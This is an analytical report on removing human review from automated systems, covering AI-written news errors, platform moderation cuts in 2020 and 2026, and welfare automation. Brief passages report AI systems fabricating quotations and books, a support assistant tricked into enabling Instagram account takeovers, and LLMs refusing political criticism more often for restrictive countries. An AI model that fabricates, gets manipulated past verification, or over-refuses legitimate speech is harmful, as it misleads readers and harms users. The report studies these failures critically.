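CNET's 53% is the share of its AI articles that it corrected, while the newspapers' 48% is the share of stories in which a source noticed an error. Newspapers correct very few of their errors, so the similar figures don't show that CNET's AI articles were about as accurate as ordinary journalism. Slate describes a study of ten newspapers in which sources found factual errors in 1,220 stories. The papers corrected 23 of those stories, or about 1% of all the stories the sources assessed.

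The comparison with that 1%, which makes CNET look more than 50 times worse than a newspaper, is just as misleading because correction counts depend heavily on how hard an organization looks for errors. CNET rechecked every AI article under intense public pressure. The newspapers did no such review, and although 130 sources said they had reported errors, the papers published only four corrections. Maier reports that after National Public Radio adopted a stricter corrections policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years.

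The errors differ as well. Sources in the American study complained most often about misquotations (21% of stories) and wrong headlines (15%). A basic explainer about interest has few quotations to get wrong and may have no interviewee to spot a mistake. Reporters also dispute much of what their sources call an error. But some of CNET's corrections dealt with vague or copied wording, which Maier's count of factual errors would have left out.

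The evidence shows that CNET's editors missed many errors, but not that its AI articles were less accurate than its human ones. To test that, CNET could have mixed its 77 AI articles with 77 explainers by its human writers and had people check them all without knowing which were which. It has never published such a test. Maier's surveys suggest that editors miss many errors even when a reporter has done the first check, which is a good reason not to rely on an editor alone to catch a machine's mistakes.

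### A supplement that nobody read

On May 18, 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times distributed "Heat Index", a 64-page guide to summer. Several of the 15 books on its reading list did not exist but were attributed to real authors. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* reports that the newspaper had licensed the guide from King Features, a Hearst-owned company that sells ready-made material to newspapers.

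Marco Buscaglia, who put the guide together, admitted to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that he had relied on AI and had not checked the results carefully enough. The Inquirer had itself printed the same guide three days before the Sun-Times did.

King Features said that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of AI. The Associated Press could not establish who at the company was responsible for editing his work (Fortune, 2025). A spokesman for Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, told 404 Media that nobody there had reviewed the guide. The Inquirer's newsroom was not involved either.

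In 2024, Melissa Bell, the chief executive of Chicago Public Media, was asked whether to keep publishing such supplements. In *What the Sun-Times’ AI blunder says about the future of journalism*, Telander quotes her as writing that she approved them quickly and did not "deeply investigate" them. Yet searching for 15 book titles online takes a few minutes, and Buscaglia had assembled the guide in February, three months before it ran. The newspapers seem to have trusted the supplier to check its own product, so one careless writer's errors reached readers in at least two cities.

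Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) points out that the scandal followed a 20% cut to the Sun-Times' editorial staff. The cut did not remove a check on the supplement, because the company had not reviewed bought-in supplements in the past either, according to its spokesman. However, the paper may have needed more outside material after losing staff.

### Failing scripts, released anyway

In December 2025 the Washington Post released an AI feature called "Your Personal Podcast" in its app. The software chooses articles based on each listener's reading history and turns them into an audio program (Chappell, 2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*). In three rounds of tests before the release, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed to meet the paper's standards, according to an internal review (Tani, 2025, *‘Iterate through’*).

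The Post had told its testers to fail a script when in doubt, so these figures probably overstate the problem. But even if half of the failures in the best round were overcautious, a third of the scripts would still have been unfit to publish. According to the review, more small changes to the AI's instructions were unlikely to help much. The product review team recommended releasing the feature anyway, with a label warning of possible errors.

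*Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that staff found misattributed and invented quotations in less than 48 hours. Sometimes the podcast presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position. Journalists had written and edited the original articles, but the software introduced errors afterwards, much as MSN's software had added its poll to a finished *Guardian* story. As with MSN's personalized feed, editors had no single version to approve.

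The Post's tests were effectively a sample audit and gave an accurate warning, but no rule required such results to stop the release. The testers could fail a script, while the product team decided whether to release the podcasts.

TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reports that a Post spokesperson said the feature was in beta, an unfinished version for public testing, and that digital products normally develop this way. Public testing is reasonable for many kinds of software, where users can see faults such as a broken button, but a listener can't tell that a quotation is invented without finding the original article and comparing the two.

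### Drafts that people did check

Other publishers have tried AI on a smaller scale with human editors. Tani reports that by December 2025 Business Insider had published fewer than a dozen AI-written stories this way, and one had needed a minor correction. This is a better record than CNET's, but it covers very few stories, and having few corrections is weak evidence of accuracy. Editors can also check a dozen stories far more carefully than they could check a dozen a day.

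The Daily Beast tried using AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories. These should be easier to check than CNET's explainers, because an editor can compare each summary with its source story. An error got through despite the trial's safeguards, according to Arana (2026) in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*.

Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of such mistakes in *AI in journalism*, including some at outlets as large as the New York Times. The list helps show how AI errors reach readers, but it leaves out the errors that editors caught before publication, so it can't be used to calculate the editors' catch rate.

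## What happened in 2020 when platforms sent their moderators home?

In mid-March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, Facebook, Google and Twitter sent their content moderators home at almost the same time and gave much of the work to software. The moderators numbered more than 30,000, according to *What happened when humans stopped managing social media content* (Scott and Kayali, 2020). At first the moderators could not work remotely because the companies worried about how they would handle users' data.

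Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation* called the move to send moderators home a "forced experiment". We can learn more from it than from most staff cuts, including the later ones at Meta and TikTok, because the reviewers left for a reason unrelated to the quality of the software and many of them soon came back. Two companies, YouTube and Facebook, published enough figures to follow what happened. YouTube removed far more videos than before, many of them wrongly. Facebook removed more hate speech but acted on far fewer posts about self-harm.

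### YouTube casts a wider net

Software is the first to flag most of the videos that YouTube removes. In the second quarter of 2020, it flagged 95% of them first, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Human reviewers normally then decide whether the flagged videos break the rules. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reports that reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter, so preventing wrongful removals is one of their main jobs.

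With few reviewers available, YouTube saw two options. It could remove only as much as the remaining reviewers could handle, keeping accuracy high but leaving more harmful videos online, or it could let software remove videos that nobody had reviewed, knowing that some were harmless. YouTube chose the second. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in these areas more than tripled. Extremism removals rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. YouTube admitted that it also removed harmless videos.

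To limit the damage, YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can eventually end a creator's channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. In effect, YouTube moved some of its human review from before a removal to after it, and creators had to ask for it.

The table combines removal figures from Tubefilter, appeal figures from MyJoyOnline (2020) and reinstatement figures from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* (2020). The percentages are calculated from these figures.

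| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | about 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Appeals on YouTube nearly doubled, but removals did too, so creators were hardly more likely to appeal a removal. But their appeals succeeded half the time, up from a quarter. In September, YouTube began bringing more reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", according to Tubefilter.

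### How many of the removals were wrong?

Let *a* be the share of removals that creators appeal, *s* the share of those appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of unappealed removals that were wrong. If reviewers decide appeals correctly, the share of all removals that were wrong is

*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

For the second quarter, *a* × *s* is 1.4%, but nobody outside YouTube knows *u*. If every unappealed removal was correct, *u* is zero and YouTube wrongly removed 161,000 videos. If one unappealed removal in ten was wrong, the total is about 1.3 million videos, or 11% of removals. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, more than 5.6 million removals were wrong, or about half.

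The 1.4% includes only errors that were successfully appealed, so it is a minimum, and the true error rate was very probably far higher. YouTube had also given creators less reason to appeal by withholding strikes.

The 50% is probably too high, because creators who know they broke the rules have little to gain from an appeal. Spam and misleading videos made up 28.3% of removals, according to MyJoyOnline, and a spammer can open a new account more easily than win an appeal. But the 50% could also be too low, because a teenager who loses a harmless video of a dare may not bother to appeal either. Reviewers confirmed only about 164,000 removals on appeal, so the appeals don't show whether the other 97% of removals were correct.

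The jump in successful appeals is also hard to interpret. Before the pandemic, an appeal often gave a video its second human review, but now it was often the first. If appeals were catching mistakes that reviewers used to catch earlier, we would expect a higher success rate. But the strikes policy could also have raised the rate, even if the software made no more mistakes than before. A creator who faces a strike might appeal even a hopeless case to protect the channel, while one who has lost only a video might appeal only if the removal seems unfair.

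Still, many of the additional videos removed seem to have been harmless. Between the two quarters, appeals rose by about 159,000 and reinstatements by 120,000. If the usual number of appeals kept succeeding at the usual rate, three-quarters of the additional ones succeeded. Removals also rose by 5.3 million, about what we would expect if the software was removing many of the "millions" of flagged videos that reviewers normally clear.

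Google's *Transparency Report* says creators have 30 days to appeal, so some of a quarter's appeals and reinstatements are for videos removed the quarter before. It also says that in a later quarter, YouTube removed about 9.5 million videos, received 482,453 appeals and reinstated 72,301 videos. Creators appealed 5.1% of removals, nearly twice the share in 2020, but won only 15% of those appeals. YouTube reinstated 0.8% of the videos it removed, close to the share in early 2020.

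YouTube could have estimated the share of wrongful removals to within about three percentage points by having reviewers check 1,000 removals chosen at random. This would have been very little work compared with the more than 300,000 appeals its staff decided in the same period, but its public account of the quarter includes no such estimate.

### Did viewers see fewer harmful videos?

YouTube used a sample audit to measure missed violations. *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* describes how reviewers judge a random sample of what people watch so the company can estimate the share of all views that go to rule-breaking videos. YouTube began publishing this rate in 2021.

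YouTube's violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules, was 0.19% in the first quarter of 2020, 0.20% in the second and 0.17% in the third, according to *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021). The margin of error was 0.015 percentage points in each of the first two quarters, so YouTube nearly doubled its removals without measurably reducing viewers' exposure to such videos. Google paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, to assess the method. He judged it sound but did not have access to the underlying data.

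The additional removals may still have worked by preventing a rise in exposure that might have occurred if YouTube had lost reviewers and changed nothing else. Nobody can check because, as far as we know, YouTube did not try that anywhere.

Or the additional removals may have done little because they took down harmless videos, or bad ones that few people would have watched. The number of removals is a poor guide to what people see. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and Nguyen, 2023) identified 10,811 posts from news sources that Facebook removed around the time of the attack on the U.S. Capitol in January 2021. In the ordinary period before the attack, removals prevented only 21% of the likes, comments and other engagement predicted without them, because the posts had already received much of it.

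### Facebook acts on fewer self-harm posts

Guy Rosen, vice president of integrity at Facebook, which also owned Instagram, wrote that the company relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide, self-injury and child exploitation (Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*). It could rely more on software for hate speech, and was expanding that software into more languages.

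The table shows how many pieces of content Facebook acted on, usually by removing them. The figures are those Facebook first published in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) and in Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

| | January–March 2020 | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
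| Instagram, child nudity and exploitation | 1 million | 479,400 | 1 million |
| Instagram, hate speech | 808,900 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |
| Facebook, suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 | 1.3 million |
| Facebook, child nudity and exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Facebook, hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

On Instagram, action on self-harm posts fell by 79% and action on child exploitation by about half. Losing one reviewer's decision could leave many posts online, because Facebook's software uses reviewers' decisions to find exact or near-exact copies of a post. Those decisions also train the detection systems, and a Facebook manager, Varun Reddy, later acknowledged that having fewer decisions had affected how well the AI worked (Quartz, 2021).

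The loss of protection may have been smaller than these percentages suggest. Rosen wrote that the company prioritized the most harmful posts, so the posts it missed may have been milder on average.

The best evidence that missing reviewers caused the fall is that the figures rose again when reviewers returned. Instagram's self-harm figure was back at 1.3 million in the third quarter and reached 3.4 million in the fourth. Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020*, attributed the second rise to "increased reviewer capacity". That can't be the whole explanation, since 3.4 million is far more than Instagram had managed with its full staff in early 2020. Facebook, now Meta, had also broadened its rules on graphic self-harm posts in the third quarter, according to its list of changes to past figures, *Corrections and adjustments* (Meta, 2024).

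According to the same list, Meta removed some self-harm posts in the second quarter but counted them as "violent and graphic" content, then reclassified them after reviewers began to return. Part of the fall was therefore due to labeling, but Meta does not say how much.

Relabeling probably doesn't explain most of the fall in self-harm removals. Instagram acted on about 4.1 million posts across the self-harm and graphic content categories in the first quarter and about 3.4 million in the second. Relabeling posts can't change that total, so it explains the whole fall only if action on other graphic posts fell by about 700,000.

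### What else changed that spring?

Instagram's numbers could also have fallen because people posted less of this material. That seems unlikely, since Brookings reported record traffic on the platforms and Facebook blamed the shortage of reviewers. But Facebook offered little direct evidence either way. For self-harm and child exploitation, it estimated only that such posts made up less than 0.05% of views on Facebook, which is too rough to show even a large increase. For adult nudity and graphic violence, it stopped calculating the share of views that quarter.

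Some outside evidence suggests that the amount of material increased. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images and has them taken down, received 44,809 public reports between late March and early July, about 50% more than in the same period a year earlier (IWF's *‘Definite jump’ as hotline sees 50% increase in public reports* (2020)). But only about one in eight reports led to a page with such images, and people stuck at home may simply have reported more of what they saw.

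Meanwhile, the number of child sexual abuse webpages taken down in a month fell by about 90%, from 14,947 to 1,498, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *89% Reduction in Removal of Child Sexual Abuse Webpages During #COVID19* (2020). The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity, thought this was because technology companies and police had fewer staff. The IWF had announced that it would run at reduced capacity too (IWF's *COVID-19 coronavirus announcement* (2020)), although its chief executive insisted that its analysts were working as normal. The pages were spread across the web, so the figures support Facebook's explanation but don't show what happened on Instagram.

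On Facebook's main site, the number of self-harm posts acted on had already dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). The moderators were gone for only about the last two weeks of that quarter, so something else must have caused most of the drop. Instagram's figure is better evidence of the effect of their absence because it had been rising until then.

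The increases in removals also don't measure how good the software was, because YouTube chose to remove more videos and Facebook improved its hate speech detection during the same months. Facebook's hate speech removals would probably have risen even if it had kept all its reviewers.

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of sending the moderators home. *The COVID-19 Mental Health Content Moderation Conundrum* (2020), an academic essay, argues that AI was poorly suited to judging posts about mental health, but doesn't measure the results. Some offices reopened before others, so researchers with access to the companies' data might still be able to compare languages that regained their reviewers early with those that regained them later.

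### Why a threshold can't replace a reviewer

YouTube and Instagram failed in opposite ways for the same underlying reason. Suppose software flags 10,000 doubtful posts, of which 3,000 break the rules. Reviewers who judge them all correctly remove those 3,000 and leave the rest up. Without reviewers, the platform can remove every flagged post, wrongly taking down 7,000, or leave them all up and miss 3,000 violations.

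The platform can also choose a threshold in between. If the half with the highest scores contains 2,000 of the violations, removing that half wrongly removes 3,000 posts and misses 1,000 violations. A different threshold changes the mix of errors, but none avoids both kinds at once, because the scores don't fully separate good posts from bad ones without the information reviewers had supplied.

Which error a platform should prefer depends on how much harm each does. If *p* is the probability that a post breaks the rules, *M* the harm of leaving up a bad post and *W* the harm of removing a good one, removal does less harm on average when

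*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

Removing a post that is 30% likely to break the rules makes sense if a missed violation is at least 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful removal. If a missed violation is 100 times as bad, which is plausible for a video that endangers a child, a 1% chance is enough. YouTube was therefore right to accept more wrongful removals in child safety than in, say, misleading titles.

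Extremism is a harder case because wrongful removals can also do serious harm. Scott and Kayali report that scores of Syrian activists, who use social media to document possible war crimes, lost their accounts overnight. A removed post about self-harm may also have been a plea for help. Facebook has not said whether such concerns made it more cautious about letting software act on these posts without human review.

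Appeals matter more when a platform accepts more wrongful removals. YouTube put extra staff on them, while Facebook largely stopped offering them. According to Facebook's figures, appeals over adult nudity on its main site fell from 2.3 million in the first quarter to 12,600 in the second, and Instagram recorded none in any category. Users could still tell the company they disagreed, and Rosen wrote that staff reviewed many of these complaints and restored some posts. The company did not count such complaints as appeals until 2022.

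The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that restorations also fell sharply. Of the posts it had removed as child exploitation, Instagram restored 16,200 (1.6% of removals) in the first quarter and 10 (0.002%) in the second. Anyone who measured errors by restorations would have concluded that Instagram had become hundreds of times more accurate just as it lost its reviewers.

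A company can find some of its own mistakes without appeals. Facebook restored 533,000 posts that it had removed from its main site as terrorist content in the second quarter, about 6% of those removals. According to EFF, none of these restorations resulted from user appeals. Facebook did not explain how it had found these posts, or why it restored only 70 of the more than 380,000 it had removed as terrorist content on Instagram.

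## What is happening as Meta and TikTok replace moderators with AI?

In 2020 the platforms wanted their moderators back, but Meta and TikTok are now cutting moderation jobs permanently and giving much of the work to better software. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can apply a written rule to a post and use context that older moderation software missed, so the failures of 2020 don't prove that the new cuts will go wrong. Some Meta employees say the cuts have already gone wrong, while Meta says its new systems make fewer mistakes than people do.

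### From half of Meta's review tasks to nine in ten

Under Meta's old system, thousands of contractors did work that included reviewing posts flagged by AI or users, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. In March 2026 Meta announced that more advanced AI would take over much of this work. Meta promised that people would still write the rules, test the models and make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account. Users can also appeal the removal of a single post, but Meta did not promise that a person would decide those appeals.

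Meta expected the transition to take a "few years", according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). In June the *Financial Times* reported a faster schedule for part of it, according to a summary in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. LLMs had already taken over half of the review requests that once went to people, and Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper's sources said Meta mainly wanted to save money to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denied this and said the new systems were better.

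Some headlines confused the share of tasks automated with the share of staff replaced. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a plan to automate 90% of review tasks. These shares can differ a lot. Suppose reviewers used to spend a minute on each of 100 posts, and AI takes the 90 easiest. If the other ten need three minutes each, people still have 30% of the original work. But going from 50% to 90% automation is a bigger change than it looks, because it removes four-fifths of the posts that people were still reviewing.

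### What Meta's employees describe

In November 2026 Meta employees told the *Guardian* that layoffs had shrunk some moderation teams by half or two-thirds. They said the automated tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and quickly removed legitimate posts, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Dupré adds that one employee repeatedly tried to contact certain teams, then found that they no longer existed. Another said that even users who knew someone at Meta now had great trouble reaching a person who could help with a complicated case.

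Employees know firsthand whether a team has vanished, but they can't reliably judge the error rate across billions of posts. They hear mostly about cases that went wrong, and some may fear for their own jobs. The most useful part of their testimony is therefore their account of being unable to reach colleagues. Employees who passed disputed removals to the right specialist were providing a layer of review, even if Meta never counted it as one. This informal review was unfair because it favored users with a contact inside the company, but if nothing has replaced it, the errors it used to catch now go uncorrected.

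One outside count comes from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a monthly rate more than six times as high. But the group can record only the takedowns it learns about, and it may hear of more as it becomes better known. Some of the accounts may also have broken the rules.

### "13 percent fewer mistakes"

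Meta answered the *Guardian* with the test results quoted earlier, in which its new systems made, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. If 10% of the humans' removals are wrong, 13% fewer mistakes would lower that to 8.7%. This gain is modest, and it could become a loss where moderators working with the old software did better than moderators alone.

At least one of Meta's tests used the right comparison. Meta reports in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that an LLM beat its "current automation and human review systems" at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities, and that user reports of such accounts later fell by 80%. But impersonation is unusually easy to check because Meta can usually find out which account belongs to the celebrity, while there is no comparable fact to settle whether a joke about a politician is satire or abuse.

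Meta's figure is an average, so both it and employees' complaints about other languages could be true. Suppose people make mistakes equally often in every language. An AI that makes 20% fewer mistakes than they do on nine-tenths of posts, and 50% more on the remaining tenth, makes 13% fewer overall. Rare kinds of post affect the average even less. If one post in 1,000 uses a particular kind of coded hate speech, an AI could make three times as many mistakes as people do on those posts and change the overall result by only 0.2 percentage points.

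CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video that celebrates the Holocaust by showing Hitler dancing at Auschwitz. The video uses a juice-box emoji as code for Jews because "juice" and "Jews" sound alike. Meta says its new systems understand emoji meanings and regional code words. That may be true, but the only early success Meta describes in detail is a fake sporting goods store, which the AI recognized by its suspicious web address and very low prices.

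Meta also says that the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. Covering a language doesn't mean moderating it well, but even a mediocre AI could be an improvement where Meta previously had neither software nor enough moderators who spoke the language. Whether moderation improves for a group of users depends on what they had before, so a single worldwide percentage is not much use to them.

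LLMs can treat countries differently. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial models from Meta and four other companies. The Board, a body of outside experts that can overrule Meta's decisions on individual posts, asked the models to write flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of the requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. Writing a flyer is a different task from judging one, so the experiment doesn't show that Meta's moderation has the same bias, but it does give Meta a reason to test its moderation country by country.

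It is also unclear which model the 13% refers to. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta gave the *Financial Times* the same two percentages in June. At about that time, Meta told its staff to switch moderation from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. In November, Meta attributed the same percentages to its "latest tests". The new model may have scored exactly the same as the old one, or Meta may still have been quoting an old result.

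Meta's claim is more believable because of how the models were trained. According to heise online, they learned partly from decisions that human reviewers made on appeals. Reviewers often have more time and information at that stage, so a model that imitates them could well outperform a contractor rushing through the first review. If so, part of the model's advantage comes from careful human work, and the contractors might also have made fewer mistakes with more time.

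Meta ran these tests itself. In March 2026 the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, urged the company in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* to publish results showing how its models perform across different cultures and conflict zones. They also welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users. In October the Board announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that it was studying the subject and had early access to Meta's new system. Other outsiders have had less access, but the Board's access is confidential, which may limit what it can publish.

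### Meta's published error rates

Meta's own figures don't show a general surge in wrongful removals. The company now publishes its "enforcement precision", the share of its removals that were correct, which in the third quarter of 2025 was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. As AI took over moderation, the share of Instagram removals that were wrong seems to have fallen from as much as 13% to about 8%.

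However, the 2025 figures may not fully predate the switch to AI. According to The Decoder, Meta replaced the first half of human review in 2025, while it was still publicly describing its LLMs as being in testing. The averages can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a "very brief period" in late 2025. If that period lasted three days, the bug raised the quarter's total by only about 3%. A bug can affect far more posts before anyone notices than a tired moderator misjudging them one at a time.

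Precision also tends to rise when a platform stops removing doubtful posts. In the earlier example of 10,000 flagged posts, removing only the higher-scoring half raised precision from 30% to 40% but left 1,000 violating posts online. Meta had moved in this direction in early 2025, when it scaled back much of its proactive moderation. Social Media Today argues that Meta reduced its mistakes by letting through more harmful posts that its systems could have caught.

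Meta checks for that with prevalence, its equivalent of YouTube's violative view rate. Prevalence stayed about the same in most categories in the first half of 2026. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to its LLMs. The prevalence of violent and graphic posts rose by about a third on Facebook and by about half on Instagram, which Meta attributes to "real world events". Wars and attacks do produce more graphic posts, but Meta was also cutting staff in those months, and the totals don't show whether the cuts contributed to the rise.

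Meta announced in March that its next reports would reflect the use of AI to help measure prevalence. If this AI and the AI that moderates posts make correlated errors, such as misreading the same emoji, a hateful post could stay online and be counted as harmless. Changing who labels the posts can also shift the figures, even if the posts don't change. Meta attributed several apparent increases in late 2025 largely to changes in how it trained its human reviewers, so the later fall in nudity could partly reflect a change in measurement.

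The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, a case decided in September 2026, shows how a possible violation can go without human review altogether. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a fake video in which a Scottish councillor appears to excuse rapes by refugees. The councillor and another person reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritize it for human review. Both appealed, and again nobody at Meta looked at it. One of them then took the case to the Board, which ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech.

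A moderator might well have left the video up too. When the Board brought the case to Meta's attention, the company decided that the video didn't break its rules, and a minority of the Board agreed that it wasn't hate speech. But the councillor certainly lost the chance to have a person consider her complaint. The post dates from before the March announcement, so selective routing was already failing to send some serious complaints to people.

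The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish indicators of accuracy and possible error rates for their automated moderation, broken down by official EU language. These figures are a much better test of the employees' complaint than Meta's global 91% and 92%, but they still depend on how a company identifies its errors. If it counts only the decisions it later reverses, it misses errors that users never appeal, as YouTube's figures did in 2020. A breakdown by EU language also doesn't show how well Meta moderates Arabic or Swahili.

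### The Instagram takeovers

In 2026, attackers tricked an AI support assistant into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts. Meta told Nebraska's attorney general that it discovered the flaw on May 31 (*Incident Notification*, 2026). The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* report that 20,225 people were affected.

Muncaster (2026), in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*, traces the takeovers to a failure to verify email addresses during password resets. Before sending a reset link, a service has to make a simple check that the address belongs to the account's owner.

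A human support agent might have become suspicious, but impostors fool human agents too. This check needs no judgment, so ordinary software can compare an address with the one on file and refuse to continue if they differ, however convincing the request sounds. People who have lost access to their old email need another way into their accounts, and a careful person may be worth the cost in those cases. It is unclear whether Meta had removed a person who used to do this check. The case looks more like MSN's poll, a new automated feature released without adequate control.

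A reviewer could also have caught the flaw before the tool launched. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* describes a separate 2025 plan to let AI assess the privacy and social risks of Meta's new products. Those reviews cover features, not the posts that moderators judge. It is unclear whether a person or an AI assessed the recovery tool, and therefore whether this plan contributed to the takeovers.

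### Project OT and the 40% rise in incidents

In August 2026 Reuters reported on Project OT, a much wider plan to replace Meta's staff with AI. Meta's leaders decided to shrink teams by 60%, but chief executive Mark Zuckerberg later changed his mind (Klaric, 2026, *The Pulse*). Reuters also reported that technical and security incidents at Meta had risen by 40%.

The loss of reviewers may well be part of the reason. An engineer who checks a colleague's change to the software also acts as a reviewer, and a team that loses half its members has less time for such checks. But too much else changed at once to blame the whole 40% on lost reviewers. *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees. A reorganized team can cause an outage because the one person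 who understood an old system now works elsewhere. Angry or frightened employees may also work less carefully.

Incidents could also rise because engineers release more changes. If AI tools helped Meta's engineers release 40% more changes, and each was as likely to cause trouble as before, incidents would rise by 40% without any decline in review. Meta could investigate this by comparing incidents per change in teams that lost many people with those in teams that lost few. Even then, a count of technical and security incidents would not measure how many posts Meta wrongly removed or violations it missed.

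### TikTok's cuts in London and Berlin

In July 2025, TikTok's moderators in Berlin went on strike over a plan to close their department of about 150 people. Their union, ver.di, said that AI and outside contractors would take over the work, and strikers complained that they had trained the machines replacing them. In August, TikTok told its London staff that hundreds of jobs in trust and safety, which includes moderation, were at risk. Some of that work was to move to other European offices and outside firms.

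TikTok said that it was concentrating the work in fewer places and making better use of technology, and that software already made more than 85% of its removals. That figure doesn't measure the software's accuracy, because it leaves out harmful videos that both the software and the moderators missed and includes harmless ones that the software wrongly took down. Moderators made the other removals, up to 15%. If TikTok dismissed them and changed nothing else, it would lose those removals, which probably include many of the harder cases, as well as the people who corrected the software's mistakes.

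The Communication Workers Union, which represents some of the London staff, called the AI immature and said the cuts would put British users at risk. The union had its own interest in the dispute, since TikTok announced the cuts shortly before a planned vote on union recognition. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, pressed TikTok for evidence that users would remain safe. Her request was reasonable because TikTok could run its old and new systems on the same sample of British videos, then have experienced reviewers check both sets of decisions without knowing which system had made them.

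TikTok's plan replaces moderators partly with AI and partly with contractors in other countries. A contractor abroad can be as careful as an employee in Berlin, but may know less about German politics and slang. If errors increased after the cuts, TikTok would have to separate the effect of the software from the effect of moving the work, which is harder when both changes are called "AI".

### Sparing people the worst material

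The best moral argument for automation is about moderators' welfare rather than accuracy. Aswad and colleagues list sparing moderators from the most harmful posts among the possible benefits of Meta's plan. If software recognizes a copy of an execution video that Meta has already banned, Meta has little reason to make another person watch it.

The moderators who remain may not be better off, though. Meta is keeping them for the most serious decisions, including reports to the police. Suppose one in 20 posts in a moderator's queue used to be graphic, and AI now handles so many of the ordinary posts that the share rises to one in five. A moderator who reviews as many posts as before sees four times as much graphic material, even if far fewer people are exposed to it overall. Meta could prevent this by giving the remaining moderators shorter shifts and more help, which would use up part of the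 savings.

Being spared graphic content is a mixed benefit for moderators who lose their jobs. The moderators in Berlin knew what the work involved, and they still went on strike when TikTok planned to cut their jobs, because they also needed the income. Their exposure is a good reason to automate the removal of graphic videos first, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the people who judge satire, political slogans or appeals over harmless posts, because that work is far less likely to traumatize anyone.

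## What happened when welfare agencies stopped checking automated accusations?

Two governments that automated accusations against people on benefits have had to reveal much more about their mistakes than Meta and TikTok, which publish too little for outsiders to count theirs. Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. Australia demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019 under a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

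Neither system used machine learning. MiDAS followed fixed if-then rules that the agency had chosen, and a federal judge wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* that it was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Robodebt's central calculation was a simple division. A fixed rule is easier to inspect than a language model, but it makes the same mistake in every case it covers.

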